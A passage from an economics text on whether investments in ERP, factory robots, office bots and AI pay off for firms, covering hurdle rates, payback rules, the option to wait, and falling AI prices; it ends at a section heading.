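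But this comparison counts a firm as an adopter in every year, including the years before it bought the system. Part of the gap must therefore reflect selection, because firms that were already better chose to buy. If firms that are already 3% more productive than their competitors all buy software that does nothing, comparing buyers with non-buyers will make the software appear to raise productivity by 3%.

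Comparing adopters with their own past largely avoids this problem. Productivity rose by 3.6% during installation and fell by 4.7% at completion, which left it about where it started. Sales per employee and inventory turnover (how fast a firm sells its stock) kept rising at completion, while profit margins slipped slightly. Hitt and colleagues had expected productivity to fall during installation, as the productivity J-curve would also suggest, but it rose. They think firms had many modules running long before they declared the project complete, and then began to pay for maintenance. The estimates are imprecise, and the data end too soon after completion to show whether productivity recovered.

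Productivity also varied with the modules a firm installed. Firms that installed only the core modules for manufacturing and finance were no more productive than non-adopters. Those that added the human resources module were about 8% more productive, and those that installed every module had a slightly smaller advantage. Selection may partly explain these differences too, because a firm that buys the human resources module may also be improving how it hires and trains people.

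In 2002 Andrew McAfee, a management researcher, reported on one American high-tech manufacturer that moved all the departments handling customer orders to a new ERP system at once. Lead times (from order to delivery) and on-time delivery got worse immediately, then improved along a learning curve, and after several months were significantly better than before. Changes in order volumes, staffing and new products did not explain the pattern well. The firm made few other changes to its processes at the time, so the dip seems to have come from staff learning the system.

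The other company, by contrast, improved at first. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Do ES Packages Drive Convergence?*, the company's North American lead time fell from 50.6 days four months before the switch to 29.5 days one month after. Performance then slipped for most of the first year before it began to improve again. A review after one month would have been too early at both companies, making the first project look like a failure and the second like a triumph.

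*Which Came First, IT or Productivity?* (Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu, 2006) tested whether firms buy ERP because they are already doing well. It used data on 623 large US customers of one software vendor between 1998 and 2005, with separate dates for when each firm bought its system and when it went live. These dates can be years apart. Scientific-Atlanta, a maker of broadband equipment, decided on ERP in 1992, bought it in December 1994 and had the full system running in January 1997. If success led firms to buy ERP, performance should have been high at the time of purchase, but it was not. After go-live, sales per employee were about 7% higher and inventory turnover about 15% higher.

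This is good evidence that ERP improved operations, but it accounts only for differences between firms that bought ERP and firms that didn't. Some buyers never went live, and a firm that gets a difficult system running may be better managed in other ways. Aral and colleagues found a negligible effect on profits, and output for given labour, capital and materials did not rise. Sales per employee can rise without any gain in efficiency, for instance if a firm pays suppliers to do work its own staff used to do. Competition may also have led firms to pass some of the benefit on to customers.

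Results also varied widely around the average. Customers that went live with ERP and bought nothing more were about 5% less productive than customers with no system running yet. Those that later added supply chain management software were about 8% more productive. Aral and colleagues think this is most likely because firms that succeed with ERP buy more software and disappointed firms stop.

Share prices reflect expected future gains, but studies of share returns after ERP adoption disagree. Hendricks, Singhal and Stratman (2007) examined 186 announcements of ERP adoption from the 1990s and found some evidence that profitability improved but none that share returns did. *Measuring The Impact Of Enterprise Resource Planning (ERP) Systems On Shareholder Value* found unusually high returns for five years among 145 firms that implemented ERP between 1994 and 2003. One possible reason for the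 difference is that the second sample consists of firms that implemented a system, whereas some of the projects announced in the first may have failed. The lack of extra returns in the first study is also weaker evidence against ERP than it seems, because a share price rises when a project does better than investors expected. A sound project that investors had foreseen would leave returns unchanged.

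### What a failed launch costs

A firm can lose more than it spends on a new system, as happened at Hershey, the American chocolate maker. In 1999 it was introducing SAP's ERP system together with Siebel's software for managing customers and Manugistics's software for planning supply. The project ran three months late, and Hershey's officials partly blamed the delay when the company missed its expected earnings by 10%.

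A bad ERP launch can leave a firm unable to ship goods that are in its warehouse, because orders, stock and deliveries all depend on the same database. A late accounting program would be unlikely to do this. Suppose a company expects to earn $300m in a year and loses 10% of that to a bad launch. The $30m loss is twice the cost of a typical ERP project, and discounting hardly reduces it because it comes early. If the chance of such a launch is one in ten, the business case should include an expected loss of $3m, or a fifth of the project's cost.

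Hershey's explanation calls for caution, because executives who have missed a profit target have an obvious reason to blame the software. The same caution applies to FoxMeyer, a $7 billion drug distributor that planned to spend $65 million on its SAP project. It went bankrupt and sued both SAP and its consultants, claiming that the software was one of the causes. Geneva Steel declared bankruptcy the day after its $8 million SAP system went live, which is surely too soon for the system's operation to have caused the bankruptcy.

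Markus (2000) nonetheless judged that the costs and risks of ERP rivalled its potential gains. Hitt and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 90% of projects finished late or over budget. Firms seem to have forecast cost and timing poorly even when they could have learned from thousands of earlier installations. The estimate is weak evidence of how many projects failed outright, because many of those that finished late or over budget were probably still worth having.

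### Factory robots

Robots change less of the firm than ERP does, and their effects are easier to measure. Using a survey of Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021) estimate in *Robots and Firms* that robots raised a firm's output by 20–25% within four years and its employment by about 10%. Labour costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points as a share of the value of production. The typical adopter thus used less labour per unit but sold enough extra units to hire more people.

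Firms that bought robots differed greatly from those that did not, even before the purchase. They were larger and more productive, and exporters were more likely to buy. Among firms of the same size, those with more skilled staff were less likely to buy them, probably because robots could do less of their staff's work. To allow for these differences, Koch and colleagues compared each firm with its own past and gave more weight to non-adopters that resembled adopters.

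Koch and colleagues also checked whether adopters had pulled ahead before they got any robots. In a simple comparison, adopters' output was already about 7% higher one survey round (four years) earlier. After the reweighting, the estimate was still about 7%, but the margin of error was wide enough to include zero. Another set of controls lowered it to about 5%, again with a wide margin of error. They find these results reassuring. A more cautious reading is that part of the 20–25% was growth already under way.

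The survey also normally included questions about robots only every four years, so the gain may have taken up to seven years. It recorded whether a firm used robots but not what the firm paid for them, so the rise in output doesn't show the return on investment. In the 2020 draft of the study, the gains in total factor productivity were small and confined to exporters, which can spread the fixed cost of automation over more sales.

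Firms that adopted robots grew partly by taking business from competitors. When firms with robots accounted for half of an industry's sales, firms without them lost about 10% of their jobs, and more of them closed. The private return on a robot therefore exceeded the gain to the industry. Comparing adopters with non-adopters also exaggerates the effect of robots when the adopters are causing the non-adopters to shrink.

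A French study, *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes* (Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues, 2023), reaches a different conclusion about jobs. It used customs records to identify robot buyers and found 859 importers among 57,110 manufacturers between 1994 and 2013. A simple comparison again shows employment about 11% higher after adoption. But these firms had already been growing faster than others for five years, and their lead in employment shrank after they adopted robots. Rising demand seems to have led them both to hire and to automate.

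To avoid this problem, Bonfiglioli and colleagues looked at firms that were likely to automate regardless of changes in their sales, because they had many replaceable jobs and belonged to industries well suited to robots. These firms cut employment more than others did, while value added per worker rose. Customs data miss robots that firms bought at home and include some that dealers imported for resale, but the measure of exposure doesn't depend on who imported what. This makes the French result on employment more convincing than the Spanish one. Both studies found that each worker produced more, which matters most to a finance director. *Robots in action* (Shahin, Ballestar de las Heras and Sanz, 2024) also reports higher output and a lower labour cost share. None of these studies can show whether the firms that declined to buy robots were wrong, as the accounting scholar Robert Kaplan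 suspected of many American manufacturers in the 1980s.

Robots spread slowly among Spanish manufacturers, from about 6% of firms in 1990 to just over 20% in 2014, though among firms with more than 200 employees the share rose from a third to about 60%. Of the 644 firms that started using robots during the survey, 62% kept them and 38% stopped at least once, including 11% that switched back and forth. Smaller firms were somewhat more likely to stop. Stopping doesn't prove that the robots failed, since a machine may have paid for itself before the firm retired it, and some of the switching may reflect careless survey answers.

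### Software that does office routines

Robotic process automation (RPA) is software that imitates what a person does at a computer, such as copying figures from one program to another or filling in forms. Each RPA program, or bot, follows fixed rules, works on top of a firm's existing programs and costs little to set up compared with ERP. The benefit is usually staff hours saved, which agencies estimate in advance and seldom check.

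Government auditors have checked some claims about the hours that software bots save. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) reported in 2022 that 14 bots were saving 13,644 hours a year. *Software bots less effective than HUD claimed, watchdog says* (Federal Times, 2023) reports that the department's inspector general could find only seven distinct bots in use, saving 1,015 hours. At about 2,100 hours per full-time job, the claimed saving equals the work of six and a half employees, and the audited saving equals less than half of one employee's work. The inspector general's own report, HUD OIG (2023), describes one bot that HUD expected to save 2,100 hours a year but that saved only 24. HUD had set no measurable standard for success, so its own procedures would not have exposed the shortfall.

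The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages property and purchasing for the US government, said its bots freed more than 240,000 hours a year. Its inspector general, GSA OIG, audited the claim and concluded in 2023 that GSA could not support it. The bots may have saved a great deal of time, but for several years no one could tell. The auditors asked for objective measures that someone else could verify (GSA OIG, 2026). GSA has since taken appropriate corrective action, according to GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan*.

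The US Internal Revenue Service lacked the cost data it needed to calculate the ROI of its bots. *Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), recommended assigning direct and indirect costs to every bot.

Three government agencies are a small sample, and private firms may keep better records because they have profits to protect. Inspectors also have reason to look where they suspect trouble. Still, of the three audits, only HUD's compared a claimed saving with a verified one, and the claim was 13 times too high.

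### Why published successes mislead

Sellers' case studies err in the other direction. Suppose 100 firms each spend $15m on a system. Forty earn an ROI of 50%, another 40 break even, and 20 lose everything they spent. The average ROI is zero. If the supplier writes up only satisfied customers who agree to appear in its publicity, its case studies will show a return of 50%, even though each may be accurate.

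This is survivorship bias, because failed projects drop out before anyone counts them. It differs from selection, which concerns which firms buy a system, and the two can add up. A well-run firm is more likely to buy a system, finish installing it and agree to an interview afterwards. Surveys of customers have a similar weakness. In an earlier survey by McAfee, 101 firms reported substantial improvements in several areas with SAP's system, but all of them had implemented it and were judging their own projects.

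The studies vary in their independence from vendors. Hitt and colleagues relied on SAP for their data, and one of them was his college's liaison with the company. Nobody else had comparable records, and the results were mixed enough that the connection seems to have introduced little bias. Studies that use company accounts or audited hours generally find smaller gains than those that rely on reports from buyers or sellers, which is a reason to discount a promised return before entering it in an NPV calculation. The right size for that discount is much less clear. HUD's experience with bots would justify dividing the promised return by 13, but that divisor would be wrong for an ERP project.

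### Which of these does AI resemble?

| | Outlay | Can the firm reverse it? | Time until it pays | Share abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERP | About $15m for a large firm, five-sixths of it on things other than licences | Hardly; consulting, training and redesigned work have no resale value | 31 months on average until benefits begin, so payback takes longer | No reliable figure; some buyers never went live |
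| Factory robots | The machines and changes to the production line; a firm can start with one | Partly; it can resell the machine but not the installation | Output gains within four to seven years; payback unknown | 27% of Spanish adopters stopped, and another 11% switched back and forth |
| Office bots | Small for each task, though the tax service did not know the full cost | Easily, if staff still know how to do the task | Potentially quick, but the audited agencies could not show it | No reliable figure |

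An AI subscription is most like an office bot. Both are cheap, easy to cancel and meant to save staff time that firms may never measure. The retailer in the earlier example would lose little if its $72,000 a year of chatbot licences turned out to be useless, and it might take a long time to notice. The hours saved by a chatbot are harder to forecast and verify than those saved by an office bot, because employees have to find their own uses for it. An office bot has one defined task, so an auditor can count how often it runs and how many minutes of work it replaces.

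Firms may also start and stop AI subscriptions often. More than a third of the Spanish robot adopters stopped using robots at least once, although buying a robot is much harder to reverse than subscribing to software. A forecast that counts every firm that has ever bought AI as a permanent user would probably overstate AI's spread.

An AI integration project has more in common with ERP. If the retailer abandons the project, it can't recover what it spent on integration and retraining. The gains come late and depend on how well people adapt. In both cases a finance director is approving a reorganisation as well as software, and ERP's record suggests budgeting for delay.

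But the retailer can give the AI system one type of query and keep staff on the rest, without replacing its whole database at once. This limits the damage if the launch goes wrong. A loss like Hershey's becomes a serious risk only when the system handles most orders and the firm has no other way to process them. AI also adds a running cost that ERP and robots mostly lack, because the firm pays for each token it uses.

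In the robot studies, large manufacturers found it easier to justify robots. AI integration also has a large fixed cost, which a firm that answers a million queries a year can justify more easily than one that answers ten thousand. We should therefore expect integration to begin in big firms, even if small ones take out subscriptions just as quickly. Firms with skilled staff tended to avoid robots, but they are less likely to avoid language models, which are aimed at much of the work those staff do.

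## Do firms turn down technology that would have paid?

In the mid-1980s, many American manufacturers were slow to buy the computer-controlled machinery that their Japanese competitors were installing. In *Must CIM Be Justified by Faith Alone?* (1986), Robert Kaplan argued that American firms were rejecting good investments because they calculated the returns badly. CIM is computer-integrated manufacturing, in which computers coordinate a factory's machines, materials and schedules. Kaplan thought net present value (NPV) was the right test, but that firms made several mistakes in applying it, all of which made automation look less profitable than it was.

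### Kaplan's argument

Kaplan's main example was Yamazaki, a Japanese machine-tool maker that spent $18m on an automated production system. The system cut the number of machines from 68 to 18, the number of employees from 215 to 12, and the average processing time from 35 days to a day and a half. Yet it saved only $6.9m in its first two years, and $3.9m of that came from a one-off reduction in stock. Even if labour savings continued at $1.5m a year for 20 years, the annual return would be under 10%. Many American firms had hurdle rates of 15% or more and would have turned the project down.

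Kaplan thought such hurdle rates were too high, and that some firms made the problem worse by mishandling inflation. A firm's cost of capital already includes expected inflation, because lenders and shareholders want compensation for rising prices. If the firm forecasts its labour savings at today's wages, it discounts for inflation that the forecast leaves out. Suppose wages rise by 4% a year and the discount rate is 10%. Labour that costs $100,000 today will cost about $148,000 in ten years, so saving it then has a present value of $57,000. A firm that leaves out the wage rises will value the saving at $39,000.

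When firms evaluated new machinery, they also wrongly assumed that their sales and margins would stay the same without it, when competitors who automated would take customers from them. Suppose the retailer considering the $1.0m AI system faces competitors with faster service. Without the system, its yearly profit would be $50,000 lower than it is now in the first year, $100,000 lower in the second, $150,000 lower in the third and $200,000 lower in the fourth. If the system prevents all these losses, its NPV at a 30% hurdle rate rises from about −$0.07m to +$0.17m.

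Finally, firms left out benefits that were hard to measure, such as better quality, shorter lead times and the ability to switch between products. Kaplan objected that leaving a benefit out amounts to valuing it at zero, which is as arbitrary as any other number. The suggested remedy was to calculate how large the unmeasured benefits would have to be for the project to break even, then ask whether they are plausibly worth that much. At a 30% hurdle rate, the retailer's system needs only about $31,000 a year of extra benefit, and a head of customer service could sensibly discuss whether faster answers are worth that. Under a two-year payback rule, it would need $150,000 a year.

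Approval limits also biased firms toward small projects. A plant manager who could approve small purchases alone would make many minor improvements over the years, each of which paid for itself, but never propose redesigning the factory. The factories that replaced the steam engine with an electric motor similarly made an improvement without a redesign.

### Why finance directors distrust unmeasured benefits

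The sponsor of a bad project can use Kaplan's argument too, because almost any system might improve quality or keep the firm competitive. If managers make these claims as often for poor projects as for good ones, headquarters can't use them to tell the two apart. The claims are also hard to check afterwards. The US housing department overstated the hours its software bots saved by a factor of 13, even though hours are much easier to count than flexibility.

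A firm may correctly expect to lose customers to competitors but overestimate how many an AI project would keep. The expected losses count in the project's favor only if it would prevent them. If the retailer's AI system prevented only a quarter of the losses in the example, because customers were mostly leaving for lower prices, its NPV at 30% would still be slightly negative.

High hurdle rates are partly a defence against optimistic forecasts, as more than half of the European finance chiefs described earlier acknowledged. They are a clumsy defence because they penalise slow projects most, whether or not the projects' sponsors exaggerate. Discounting the retailer's gains at 30% instead of 10% reduces their total value as much as cutting every forecast by 36%. If all the gains came in the first year, the equivalent cut would be only 15%. A firm that distrusts its managers' forecasts would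 do better to reduce the forecasts directly.

Kaplan's break-even calculation holds up fairly well against these objections because it doesn't require anyone to invent a value for the unmeasured benefits. But it can't show how often firms reject projects that would have paid, because that depends on the returns firms demand and the projects they turn down.

### How high are firms' hurdle rates?

Firms mostly use the methods that textbooks recommend. Graham and Harvey surveyed 392 CFOs in the United States and Canada for *The Theory and Practice of Corporate Finance* (2001). About three-quarters always or almost always used NPV, and a similar share used IRR. But 57% also relied on the payback period, and small firms used it almost as often as NPV.

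Firms seem to demand higher returns than textbook theory recommends. In *A CEO Survey of U.S. Companies' Time Horizons and Hurdle Rates*, Poterba and Summers (1995) found that chief executives of large American companies required an average of 12.2% a year after inflation. That was well above what shareholders had historically earned, and far above what lenders had. In *Why Do Firms Use High Discount Rates?*, Jagannathan, Matsa and colleagues (2016) also found that firms required returns well above their cost of capital. They attributed the gap largely to a shortage of managers' time and other organisational resources, rather than of money.

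If they are right, a firm can sensibly turn down a project that would have paid. Suppose the retailer has only one team that can integrate new software, and it can work on either the AI system, with an IRR of 26.6%, or a stock-control project with an IRR of 40%. The firm loses nothing by rejecting the AI system if the team works on a better project of similar size instead. But the economy still gets the AI system later than if the firm had two such teams.

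The surveys asked each firm for its rate only once, so they couldn't show whether rates changed over time or affected investment. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, collected about 7,000 observations of discount rates and perceived costs of capital from transcripts of the conference calls in which companies discuss their results with analysts. The data cover 3,000 firms in 20 countries since 2001. Discount rates were on average 3 percentage points above the cost of capital, and the gap was larger in firms with little competition or with financial or organisational constraints.

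Most firms changed their discount rate less than once every five years. Discount rates barely moved within two years of a change in the cost of capital, although they eventually reflected most of it. Over intervals of one to two years, about 65% of firms revised their estimate of the cost of capital but only about 15% revised their discount rate, so inattention by finance staff doesn't explain the delay. Gormsen and Huber suggest that firms may want to keep their investment rules clear and stable.

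Discount rates do seem to affect how much firms invest. When a firm raised its rate, it invested less the following year. Firms with higher rates also earned higher returns on their later projects, as we would expect if they were turning down projects with moderate returns. In the United States, the gap between discount rates and the perceived cost of capital widened from 3 percentage points in 2002 to 5 in 2020, because the cost of capital fell and discount rates mostly didn't. By 2019, the country's capital stock was about 20% below what a standard model of investment predicted, and accounting for the wider gap removes most of the shortfall. The estimated shortfall depends on the model, and a firm may also raise its rate because its prospects have worsened. Still, the evidence suggests that high discount rates prevent a good deal of investment that would have covered its cost of capital.

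Adding 3 points to a 10% cost of capital would not hold back the retailer's project, however. It would reduce the NPV from $0.46m to about $0.35m, and adding 5 points would reduce it to about $0.29m. *Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) reports that most firms use a single discount rate in their NPV calculations, so a stated rate of 13% or 15% would normally apply to AI as well. A payback rule can require a far higher return than that, and a two-year rule would reject the retailer's project.

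How much more depends on how long the project lasts. The table shows the minimum yearly return that a project with equal yearly gains must earn to meet each rule.

| Years of gains | Return needed for payback in two years | Return needed for payback in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 62% |
| 3 | 23% | 84% |
| 4 | 35% | 93% |
| 5 | 41% | 97% |
| 10 | 49% | 100% |

A two-year payback rule is very strict for a machine that lasts ten years, but fairly ordinary for software that a firm expects to replace after three. A firm that sets a short payback period for AI may therefore believe the system will soon be obsolete. That belief is more plausible for the model than for the cleaned-up data and redesigned work around it, which the firm can keep when it changes supplier.

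### Half of the energy savings went unused

A direct test of whether firms turn down profitable technology requires data on the projects they rejected, which ordinary company records rarely include. A US government programme that offers manufacturers free energy audits collects this data. Teams of engineering students and academics visit a small or medium-sized factory, measure things like lighting and air leaks, and recommend specific improvements with an estimated cost and saving. Six to nine months later, they phone to ask which ones the factory has adopted.

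Anderson and Newell (2004), in *Information programs for technology adoption*, analysed 38,920 recommendations made to 9,034 plants between 1981 and 2000. The average project cost $7,400 and was expected to save $5,600 a year, and the mean payback period was 1.29 years. The plants adopted only 53% of the recommendations. Their choices implied that a typical plant required payback within one to two years, which is equivalent to a return of 50–100% a year on a project lasting ten years or more. This matched the payback rules that plant managers had reported in other surveys.

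The rejected projects would have cost $186m in total and, on the auditors' estimates, saved $117m a year. If the savings lasted ten years, the projects' combined NPV at a 10% discount rate would be over $500m. For it to be zero, the auditors would have had to overestimate the savings almost fourfold.

But the estimates seem to have left something out. Adoption depended surprisingly little on the payback period. Plants turned down about 35% of the projects that were estimated to pay for themselves within days, yet accepted about 40% of those estimated to take nine years. Plants following a strict payback rule would not have chosen this way. Changes to how a factory operated, such as scheduling and maintenance, were among the cheapest projects and the quickest to pay for themselves, but plants adopted only half of them. Anderson and Newell suspect that some required a temporary shutdown, whose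 cost the auditors hadn't included.

The reasons the plants gave also suggest that most of the rejected projects may not have been worth doing, because of extra costs, risks or uncertainty. Bureaucracy inside the firm apparently blocked others, and many answers were too vague to classify. The plants also responded about 40% more strongly to a project's cost than to its yearly savings, although a given percentage change in either has the same effect on the payback period. This may be because managers trusted the price of a new motor more than a forecast of its savings.

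The audits are good evidence that firms demand very short paybacks even for familiar technology, and weaker evidence that this is a mistake. They also show that information alone is often not enough, since these plants got free advice from people with nothing to sell and still did not act on half of it. Staff at some plants had used the audit to persuade senior managers of savings the staff already knew about, so the information may have mattered most as support for people who lacked the authority to spend.

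Savings from AI are less certain than savings from efficient lighting. An auditor can calculate how much electricity a new lamp will use, but the retailer's saving from AI depends on how staff and customers behave. So we should expect managers to discount the promised savings from AI at least as heavily.

### When employees lose from a better method

A firm can also reject a profitable technology because the people who know most about it would lose from using it. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) studied this among football makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*. They invented a way to cut the balls' panels from sheets of artificial leather with less waste, and gave it to a random selection of factories. Although nearly all of these factories stood to gain, few were using it after 15 months.

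The factories typically paid cutters by the piece. The new method slowed the cutters down at first, which reduced their pay, while the savings on material went to the owner. Some employees misled owners about how well it worked. An owner who relied on their reports could do the arithmetic correctly and still reject the method.

To test this explanation, Atkin and colleagues ran a second experiment among factories that already had the technology. At some of these factories, they offered one cutter and one printer about a month's earnings for showing the owner that they could use it. Adoption rose significantly. The payment was tiny compared with what a factory could save, so cost hadn't been the obstacle. Owners could have offered such payments themselves, but they first had to know that the technology was worth having.

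The sample was small, and piece rates are unusual in offices, but the same conflict could easily arise with AI. If the retailer pays its customer-service staff by the number of queries they close, a system that slows them down for three months will cut their pay. If the staff expect the system to replace them, they have even less reason to report that it works well. A finance director would see a disappointing trial and an unattractive NPV. The remedy would be to change how the firm pays staff during the trial rather than to lower the hurdle rate.

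### Was money scarce in 2026?

A firm may also turn down a project because it can't raise the money. Borrowing became more expensive in 2026. The Richmond Fed, a regional bank of the US central bank, noted in September that benchmark 10- and 30-year borrowing rates had recently reached their highest levels in nearly 20 years. On 16 September the central bank raised its own rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to 3.75–4%, the first increase since 2023.

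Even so, the Richmond Fed concluded from its September CFO Survey that firms as a whole were not meaningfully constrained, with some important exceptions among smaller ones. Apollo's *Monetary Policy Is Not Restrictive*, a note from an investment company, cites a Federal Reserve survey for the third quarter in which 19% of firms said that financing costs or access to credit were limiting their investment and spending plans. Financing was at least as much of an obstacle three years earlier, when about 20% of large firms and more than 30% of small ones reported such limits in the Richmond Fed's *Data & Results* (2023). Economists did not generally think money was tight either. Nearly half of respondents to the *Economic Policy Survey* (2026) by NABE, an American association of business economists, considered monetary policy too stimulative.

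In the September CFO Survey, which had 517 respondents, 20% of small firms were too constrained to cover their costs or pursue new opportunities, compared with about 10% of larger ones (Once, 2026, *CFO survey signals rising rate fears as small firm stress mounts*). Among firms holding back on capital spending, 42% cited financing conditions or a need to preserve cash, up from 32% six months earlier. These firms may well have turned down projects that would have paid.

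For firms that can borrow, higher interest rates make little difference to a project like the retailer's. A quarter-point rise in the discount rate lowers its $0.46m NPV by about $9,000, and a two-point rise would lower it by about $70,000. If Gormsen and Huber's findings still hold, most firms wouldn't change their discount rates for years anyway.

Much AI spending also needs no borrowing. *Capital and AI Investment in the Fifth District* (Ngo and Waddell, 2026) describes a June survey of more than 250 firms in the Richmond Fed's region. Among those whose capital investment had grown, 40% put none of it into AI, and another 30% put in between 1% and 9%. Some of their other AI spending was recorded elsewhere in their accounts. One computer services firm said its answer left out a significant investment of staff time in building its own tools. Spending that needs no loan may explain why small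 firms could be both the most constrained and, according to the Richmond Fed's *CFO Outlook for 2026* (2025), particularly likely to expect higher spending on AI, since a firm that can't get a loan for an integration project can still pay for a few subscriptions.

One expert nonetheless expects rising rates to hold AI back. *CFOs face a tough choice on AI spending as borrowing costs rise* (Estrada, 2026) reports a talk to finance chiefs by Mark Williams, a former Federal Reserve bank examiner. He told them to assume that the cost of capital was going up and predicted that firms would cut AI spending. He also warned that firms that did nothing would lose their competitive edge, which is Kaplan's point about the false baseline. The survey evidence suggests that higher borrowing costs will mainly constrain small firms and those already heavily in debt.

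### Would AI meet the usual payback rules?

CFOs' expectations suggest that much of the return on AI would come too late for a two-year rule. PYMNTS's *Nearly 4 in 10 CFOs See Gen AI Paying Off* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 60 CFOs at American companies with revenue of at least $1bn. Asked when generative AI would produce very positive returns, 39.1% said within one to two years, 34.8% said three to five years and 26.1% said six years or more. About 61% therefore expected a longer wait than the typical factory in the energy audits would have accepted.

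The comparison is rough. A project can earn back its cost well before its returns are "very positive", so some of the CFOs who said three to five years may have expected payback within two. Large companies are also more likely than small factories to rely on NPV, which gives some weight to later gains. The answers were also unstable. In July 2025, no CFO surveyed had expected very positive returns within two years. Either early projects went unusually well over the next five months, or many of these answers were guesses.

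The CFOs' estimates of how long it would take to embed generative AI throughout their companies moved the other way, from an average of 3.19 years in July to 6.28 years in December. PYMNTS interprets the two changes to mean that targeted projects can pay off quickly, while full deployment takes much longer. If so, a company that requires each stage to pay back within two years will approve the chatbot and the document search but may never fund the reorganisation that would connect them, much like Kaplan's plant managers with their small purchases.

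## When does it pay a firm to wait for cheaper AI?

A firm that turns down an AI project this year can usually approve it next year, when the technology will probably be better and cheaper. The textbook NPV rule compares investing now with never investing, so a firm that follows it can approve a project that would be worth more if it started a year later.

### The option to wait

Economists call the freedom to invest later a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share later at a set price. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) sets out the theory. The option is valuable when the firm can't recover its outlay, doesn't know what the project will earn and can choose when to invest. Pindyck (1990) noted in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* that most investment spending is hard to recover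 and easy to delay.

Suppose a system costs $1m and will earn either $0.25m or $0.05m a year indefinitely, with equal odds. The firm will find out which in a year's time, whether or not it has invested. At a 10% discount rate, the average earnings of $0.15m a year are worth $1.5m, so investing now has a net present value of $0.5m. If the firm waits, it will invest only in the good case, where the system is worth $2.5m. An even chance of a $1.5m net gain in a year's time is worth about $0.68m today. Waiting is better, even though the firm gives up a year's income, because it avoids paying $1m for a system worth $0.5m. With the same spread between the two cases, the firm should invest at once only if average earnings exceed about $0.183m a year, which is a return of 18.3% against a 10% cost of capital.

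Some of the gap between firms' hurdle rates and their cost of capital may be a rough allowance for the value of waiting. But most firms use one discount rate for all projects, so they also apply the allowance to projects they could easily reverse.

Waiting only helps if the firm learns something in the meantime. A retailer that doesn't know whether its customers will accept answers from an AI system has to try the system on some of them, since it can't learn this by watching the price of models fall.

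There is good evidence that uncertainty makes firms cautious. Bloom, Bond and van Reenen (2007), in *Uncertainty and Investment Dynamics*, studied how manufacturing firms' investment responded to changes in demand. Going from the lower to the upper quartile of uncertainty typically halved the first-year response. The study measured uncertainty about a firm's business in general, though, and a firm that expects AI to improve may be fairly certain that it will.

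### A known fall in price

Waiting can pay even without any uncertainty. Suppose a system costs $K_0$ now or $K_1$ next year, and earns $B$ at the end of each year it is in use. Investing now costs $K_0$. Waiting costs $K_1$ a year from now, plus the first year's benefit, which the firm loses. At a discount rate of $r$, waiting is better when

$$K_0 > \frac{K_1 + B}{1+r}, \quad\text{or}\quad K_0(1+r) - K_1 > B$$

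The left side of the second inequality is the saving on the outlay, including a year's return on the money the firm hasn't yet spent.

Suppose an AI project requires an outlay of $1m and yields $0.3m a year, and the firm's discount rate is 10%. Waiting a year breaks even if the outlay falls by 20%, to $0.8m. If the outlay halves, waiting saves $0.6m, including a $0.1m return on the deferred $1m, and forgoes $0.3m in benefits. The firm is then better off by about $0.27m in today's money.

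If the outlay falls by a fraction $f$ in a year, then under the rule a firm should invest now only if $B/K_0$ is at least $r + f$. An expected 20% fall raises the required first-year return from 10% to 30%, and a halving raises it to 60%. But the wait needn't be long. If the outlay keeps halving, a firm with $B/K_0$ of 30% breaks even on a second year of waiting and loses money on a third, because each year of waiting forgoes the same $B$ while the possible saving shrinks.

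The rule assumes that the system either stays useful forever or stops being useful on a date that doesn't depend on when the firm installs it. If the system lasts five years from installation, waiting postpones the benefits without losing any, and a fall in price of just 1.4% justifies a year's delay. The first assumption probably suits AI better, since a firm is more likely to retire a system because something better has arrived than because it has reached a certain age.

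### How fast is AI getting cheaper?

The research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

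The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, by a factor of 75 a year at first and 4.7 a year two years later. A firm that needs the best model therefore has more to gain from waiting than a firm whose task an older model can already do.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that quality-adjusted list prices per token fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Almost all of this decline came from new models that did more for a similar price, while the prices of existing models barely moved. Zhu found no clear decline in the price per completed task, but had token counts from only one date, in mid-2026, and says these data can't be used to test Epoch AI's estimate.

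The two estimates also measure different things. Epoch AI tracks the price of the cheapest model that is good enough, whereas Zhu's index covers all models on sale. A firm will get roughly the 13-fold fall only if it keeps switching each task to the cheapest model that can do it. A firm that always buys the newest model may pay as much as before, though for a better model.

### Metered use has little to gain from waiting

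A firm that pays by the token has almost no upfront spending to lose. Suppose an employee spends $7 on tokens to save $10 worth of time. The same tokens might cost 54 cents next year, but using them today doesn't raise next year's price, so waiting would only lose the firm the $3 gain. In the formula, $K_0$ and $K_1$ are both zero, so waiting can never be better.

A task that costs $12 in tokens and saves $10 doesn't pay yet, so the firm should wait until the cost falls below $10. Falling prices make more tasks worth giving to AI, but they aren't a reason to postpone tasks that already pay. Total bills can rise even as prices fall, because firms use AI for more work.

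A long contract changes this, because it turns metered use into a commitment. Martindale (2026), in *The price of AI is crashing*, notes that vendor loyalty and subscription schemes have limited appeal when prices fall so fast. Suppose a firm commits to $1m of AI use a year for three years at today's prices. If prices fall by 40% a year, as in Zhu's estimate, the firm will pay $3m for what it could have bought for $1.96m. It would need a discount of about 35% to break even. The firm can avoid this by signing a shorter contract, without delaying its use of AI.

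### Custom integration can become obsolete

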